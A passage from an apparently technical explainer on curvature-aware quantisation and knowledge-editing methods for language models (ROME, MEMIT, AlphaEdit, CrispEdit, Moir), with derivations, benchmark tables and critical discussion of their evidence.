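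A good solution for each layer doesn't guarantee a good network, because each layer receives inputs from layers that the method has already changed, and errors build up with depth. *CMPQ* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference ΔX between a layer's inputs in the quantised and original models, then adds a multiple of ΔXΔXᵀ to XXᵀ. This is a form of damping that is strongest in the directions with the largest accumulated errors.

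| Qwen3-8B, weights at 2 bits | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9% |
| GPTQ | 39.3% |
| GPTAQ | 52.1% |
| CMPQ | 58.1% |

Guessing would score about 37.5%, so GPTQ's layer-by-layer solutions produce a nearly useless model at this precision. GPTAQ also corrects for changed inputs, by changing the target that each layer tries to match. It is the fairer comparison for CMPQ because, like CMPQ, it searches for the best range in which to round the weights. At 3 bits, where less error builds up, GPTAQ beat CMPQ on the 4-billion-weight model, 69.5% to 67.1%.

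### Writing a fact into a layer

ROME (Meng et al., 2022) treats one matrix in a transformer's MLP block as a lookup table. The MLP block is the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. The matrix maps an input vector, called the key, to an output vector. To change a fact, ROME first uses an optimiser to find an output that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix to return this output for the subject's key, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

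Let k* be the subject's key, r the change in output it needs, and C the average of kkᵀ over the keys in some sample text. The aim is to

minimise tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), subject to ΔW k* = r.

The quantity to minimise is the average squared change in the layer's output on the sample. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero makes every row of ΔW a multiple of C⁻¹k*, and the constraint then fixes the multiples:

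ΔW = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

This is the Optimal Brain Surgeon calculation with a different constraint. Up to a constant, C is again the exact Hessian of the layer's least-squares problem, and it has an inverse only if the sampled keys span every input direction. In OLMo-2 7B, the edited matrices have 11,008 inputs, so this takes at least 11,008 keys. The usual sample of 100,000 Wikipedia articles supplies about 55 million, but they may have almost no component in some directions.

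The earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows what happens then. Suppose that on the sample x₁² averages 1, x₂² averages 0.0001 and the two inputs are uncorrelated. To raise the output by 1 at the key (1,1), ROME's formula adds 0.0001 to w₁ and 0.9999 to w₂. This edit is optimal for the sample, whose predictions hardly change, but it also raises the output by almost 1 for a text about a different subject with the input (0,1), which could be very damaging.

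MEMIT (2023) makes many edits at once and replaces the strict constraint with a penalty. In Kwon, Kim and colleagues' *Moir* (2026), the formula is

ΔW = R K_newᵀ (K_past K_pastᵀ + K_new K_newᵀ + λ_M C)⁻¹,

where the columns of K_new are the keys to edit, the columns of R are the output changes they need, and K_past holds the keys of earlier edits. The number λ_M sets how strongly MEMIT protects the sample. (The paper writes λ, which is the learning coefficient here.)

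### Why the output side cancels

None of these formulas accounts for how sensitive the rest of the network is to the layer's output. K-FAC captures this sensitivity in its output-side matrix S. Minimising tr(S ΔW C ΔWᵀ) would penalise changes to sensitive outputs more heavily.

Kwon and colleagues prove that, under a strict constraint, this makes no difference. The stationarity condition becomes 2S ΔW C = M K_newᵀ, where M holds the Lagrange multipliers. Solving the constraint for M introduces another factor of S, which cancels the first, and what remains is

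ΔW = R (K_newᵀC⁻¹K_new)⁻¹ K_newᵀC⁻¹.

This is because R already specifies every output change at the edited keys. The edit can vary only in how it uses the inputs, so C is the only information about what to preserve.

The result applies less broadly to the methods people use. MEMIT approaches the strict constraint only as λ_M shrinks to zero. At any other value, adding S to its penalty would change the answer, because MEMIT could then fall further short of R in the sensitive outputs. The MEMIT and AlphaEdit formulas both leave out S by design. An editor that chose the output change and the weight change together could also use S.

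### Flat directions as room to edit

AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) projects its updates into the null space of C. If ΔW k = 0 for every stored key, the layer's output on those keys stays exactly the same, however large ΔW is. The null space of C is therefore safer than the valley of the toy loss, which is flat only for small moves. With millions of keys, however, few directions are exactly unused, so the method treats eigenvalues below a threshold as zero. As a result, an edit can slightly change the layer's output on the stored keys, and the change grows with the size of the edit. Kwon and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.0005 to 0.02.

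Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, look for flat directions of the loss instead of unused input directions. They want to lower the loss on a set of edits while limiting the change on a sample that represents the model's existing abilities. They measure this change with the same Bregman divergence as Bae and colleagues, so the curvature matrix is again the Gauss-Newton matrix and the model doesn't have to be at a minimum. The algorithm never inverts that matrix:

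1. Compute the input-side and output-side K-FAC matrices for each layer to be edited, using the sample.
2. Find their eigenvectors. Each pair of one input-side and one output-side eigenvector is a direction in weight space, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
3. Block the steepest directions that together hold a chosen share of the total curvature, usually 70% or 90%.
4. Fine-tune on the edits, removing the blocked directions from the gradient at every step.

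K-FADE takes shorter steps in steep directions, whereas CrispEdit forbids them. It doesn't need to forbid many. In the earlier example of ten million eigenvalues, the steepest 67,000 hold 70% of the curvature, so blocking them leaves over 99% of the directions free. (CrispEdit's settings list Adam as the optimiser, whose rescaling can push a step partly back into the blocked directions unless the code projects it again.)

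Ikram and colleagues also prove that, for a single layer, AlphaEdit's null space lies inside that of the Gauss-Newton matrix. If ΔW maps every stored input to zero, adding it to the weights doesn't change the layer's output on those inputs. The derivative of the network's output along ΔW is therefore zero, and so is the Gauss-Newton curvature. They call AlphaEdit's space a strict subset, but their proof doesn't rule out the two spaces being equal. For example, when a is fixed at 1 in the toy network, neither null space allows any change to b. The proof covers only exact null spaces, while both methods use thresholds in practice.

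Any directions that CrispEdit allows and AlphaEdit doesn't are also less safe. Suppose a layer feeds a ReLU unit whose input is −1 on all the sampled text. AlphaEdit would keep that input at −1. CrispEdit could raise it, because the unit is off and the Gauss-Newton matrix therefore has no curvature in that direction. Raising the input to −0.5 changes nothing, but raising it to 1 switches the unit on.

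### How well CrispEdit works

Ikram and colleagues first tested the idea by fine-tuning a digit classifier to recognise clothing. The classifier was small enough to compute its exact Hessian. Projecting with the Hessian gave the best balance between the old and new tasks. The Gauss-Newton matrix came close, K-FAC tracked it reasonably well, and projecting with input covariances alone did worse.

They then made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows results for ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. "Prompted" means a short instruction to answer came before the question. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

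| Method | Edits correct, prompted | Edits correct, question only | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning, one tuned layer | 69.5% | 25.2% | 69.5% | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
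| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

CrispEdit had the best balance of edit success and retained ability, and took about four minutes, while AlphaEdit took over seven hours. AlphaEdit did better on bare questions from the other two datasets. On WikiBigEdit, its accuracy on these questions was 73.9%, compared with 28.4% for CrispEdit, though AlphaEdit again lost more of the model's other abilities.

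The evidence that CrispEdit preserves abilities is less precise than it appears in the table. Each ability test used 200 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about three points. Ikram and colleagues report an average loss below 1%, which is too small for any one of these tests to detect. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer, which uses no curvature, also preserved the model's abilities, so CrispEdit's clearest advantage over that method is that more of its edits succeed.

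The projection helps, because removing it from CrispEdit sharply reduced the model's abilities. But CrispEdit still worked with only 100 samples, or when it blocked only half of the total curvature. As with elastic weight consolidation, a rough estimate of which directions matter seems to be enough.

### What low-curvature weights do

Deleting low-curvature directions would do little harm if they were unimportant. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to stop language models from reciting training text by splitting weight matrices into the same kind of K-FAC directions and deleting the flattest.

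They expected memorised text to depend on directions that are flat on average. Suppose each of 10,000 examples relies on its own direction, which has a curvature of 1 on that example and zero on the others. Each direction's average curvature is then 0.0001, while a direction that every example relies on, with a curvature of 1 on each, still averages 1.

The edit to OLMo-2 7B changed two matrices in each of three late layers, keeping the directions that held 60% of the curvature. The model had completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly, which fell to 3.4% after the edit. For famous quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8 (lower is better). Deleting small singular values, which needs no curvature, worked about as well on this model, with rates of 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations.

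Other abilities suffered unequally.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia, with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

In one maths problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% relative to the original model on the names of company chief executives, which were among the rarest facts tested, and barely changed on some common facts. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model uses these directions for arithmetic because it has memorised sums or because exact calculation needs delicate, rarely used mechanisms.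 They also expect that further training could restore some of the memorised text.

These losses don't contradict CrispEdit's good maths score, since deleting a direction's whole contribution is usually a much larger change than making a small edit along it. But they weaken the premise that edits along flat directions are harmless. In the example with 10,000 separate directions, moving one unit along one of them raises the average loss by only 0.00005 but raises the loss on that direction's own example by 0.5. An editor that measured average curvature perfectly would still allow that move. CrispEdit's ability tests don't focus on rare facts, where this kind of damage is most likely.

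### Many edits in a row

Repeated edits can turn small errors into large ones. In the toy network, one move of (0.1, −0.1) from (1,1) barely raises the loss, but ten such moves end at (2,0) and raise it ten thousand times as much. As with K-FADE, recomputing the curvature after each move would avoid most of this increase.

CrispEdit's sequential version adds the curvature of each batch of edits to its stored matrices so that later batches don't overwrite earlier ones. It doesn't remeasure the original sample's curvature at the new weights, although Ikram and colleagues did recompute curvature in their digit experiment whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. After 3,000 ZsRE edits in batches of 100, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct still scored 74.0% on GSM8K, so outdated curvature had not yet visibly lowered its score on that test.

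Other editors broke down much sooner. Kwon and colleagues used MEMIT to make edits one at a time to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, with the standard Wikipedia sample for C. Retained ability, measured as the harmonic mean of six benchmark scores, fell to about zero within 100 to 1,000 edits in all three models. A total failure on one benchmark brings this mean to zero. On Llama 3.1, the edits themselves stopped working after about 200.

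Mathematics and programming collapsed first while encyclopedic knowledge held up, so the team suspected the sample used to compute C. They made 2,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, whose training data is public, and computed C from three different sources.

| Source of C | Programming (HumanEval) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Wikipedia sample | 14.0% | 35.2% |
| Wikipedia, from another collection | 23.2% | 37.8% |
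| The model's pretraining mixture | 23.8% | 48.5% |

The maths results fit their explanation. The programming results fit it less well, since a different copy of Wikipedia helped almost as much as the full mixture, which includes code. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so some of the difference may be noise.

Most models' training data isn't public, so Kwon and colleagues have the model generate its own sample. Their method, Moir, starts each text with one random token and has the model continue from there. Starting from the usual opening token instead produces mostly chat-style replies, which cover fewer subjects. After 20,000 simultaneous AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K with the self-generated sample and 10.9% with Wikipedia. After 5,000 sequential edits, the scores were 56.6% and 0.2%. The editing algorithm was the same in each comparison, so changing the model along directions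 that are flat on Wikipedia did harm its mathematics.

CrispEdit also used Wikipedia for its sample, yet it kept the model's maths ability through 3,000 edits, so a narrow sample doesn't always lead to collapse. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models and the number of edits differ. How far the weights move probably matters too. CrispEdit fine-tunes for at most 25 steps and can stop once the model has learned the edits, while AlphaEdit aims for an output change fixed in advance.
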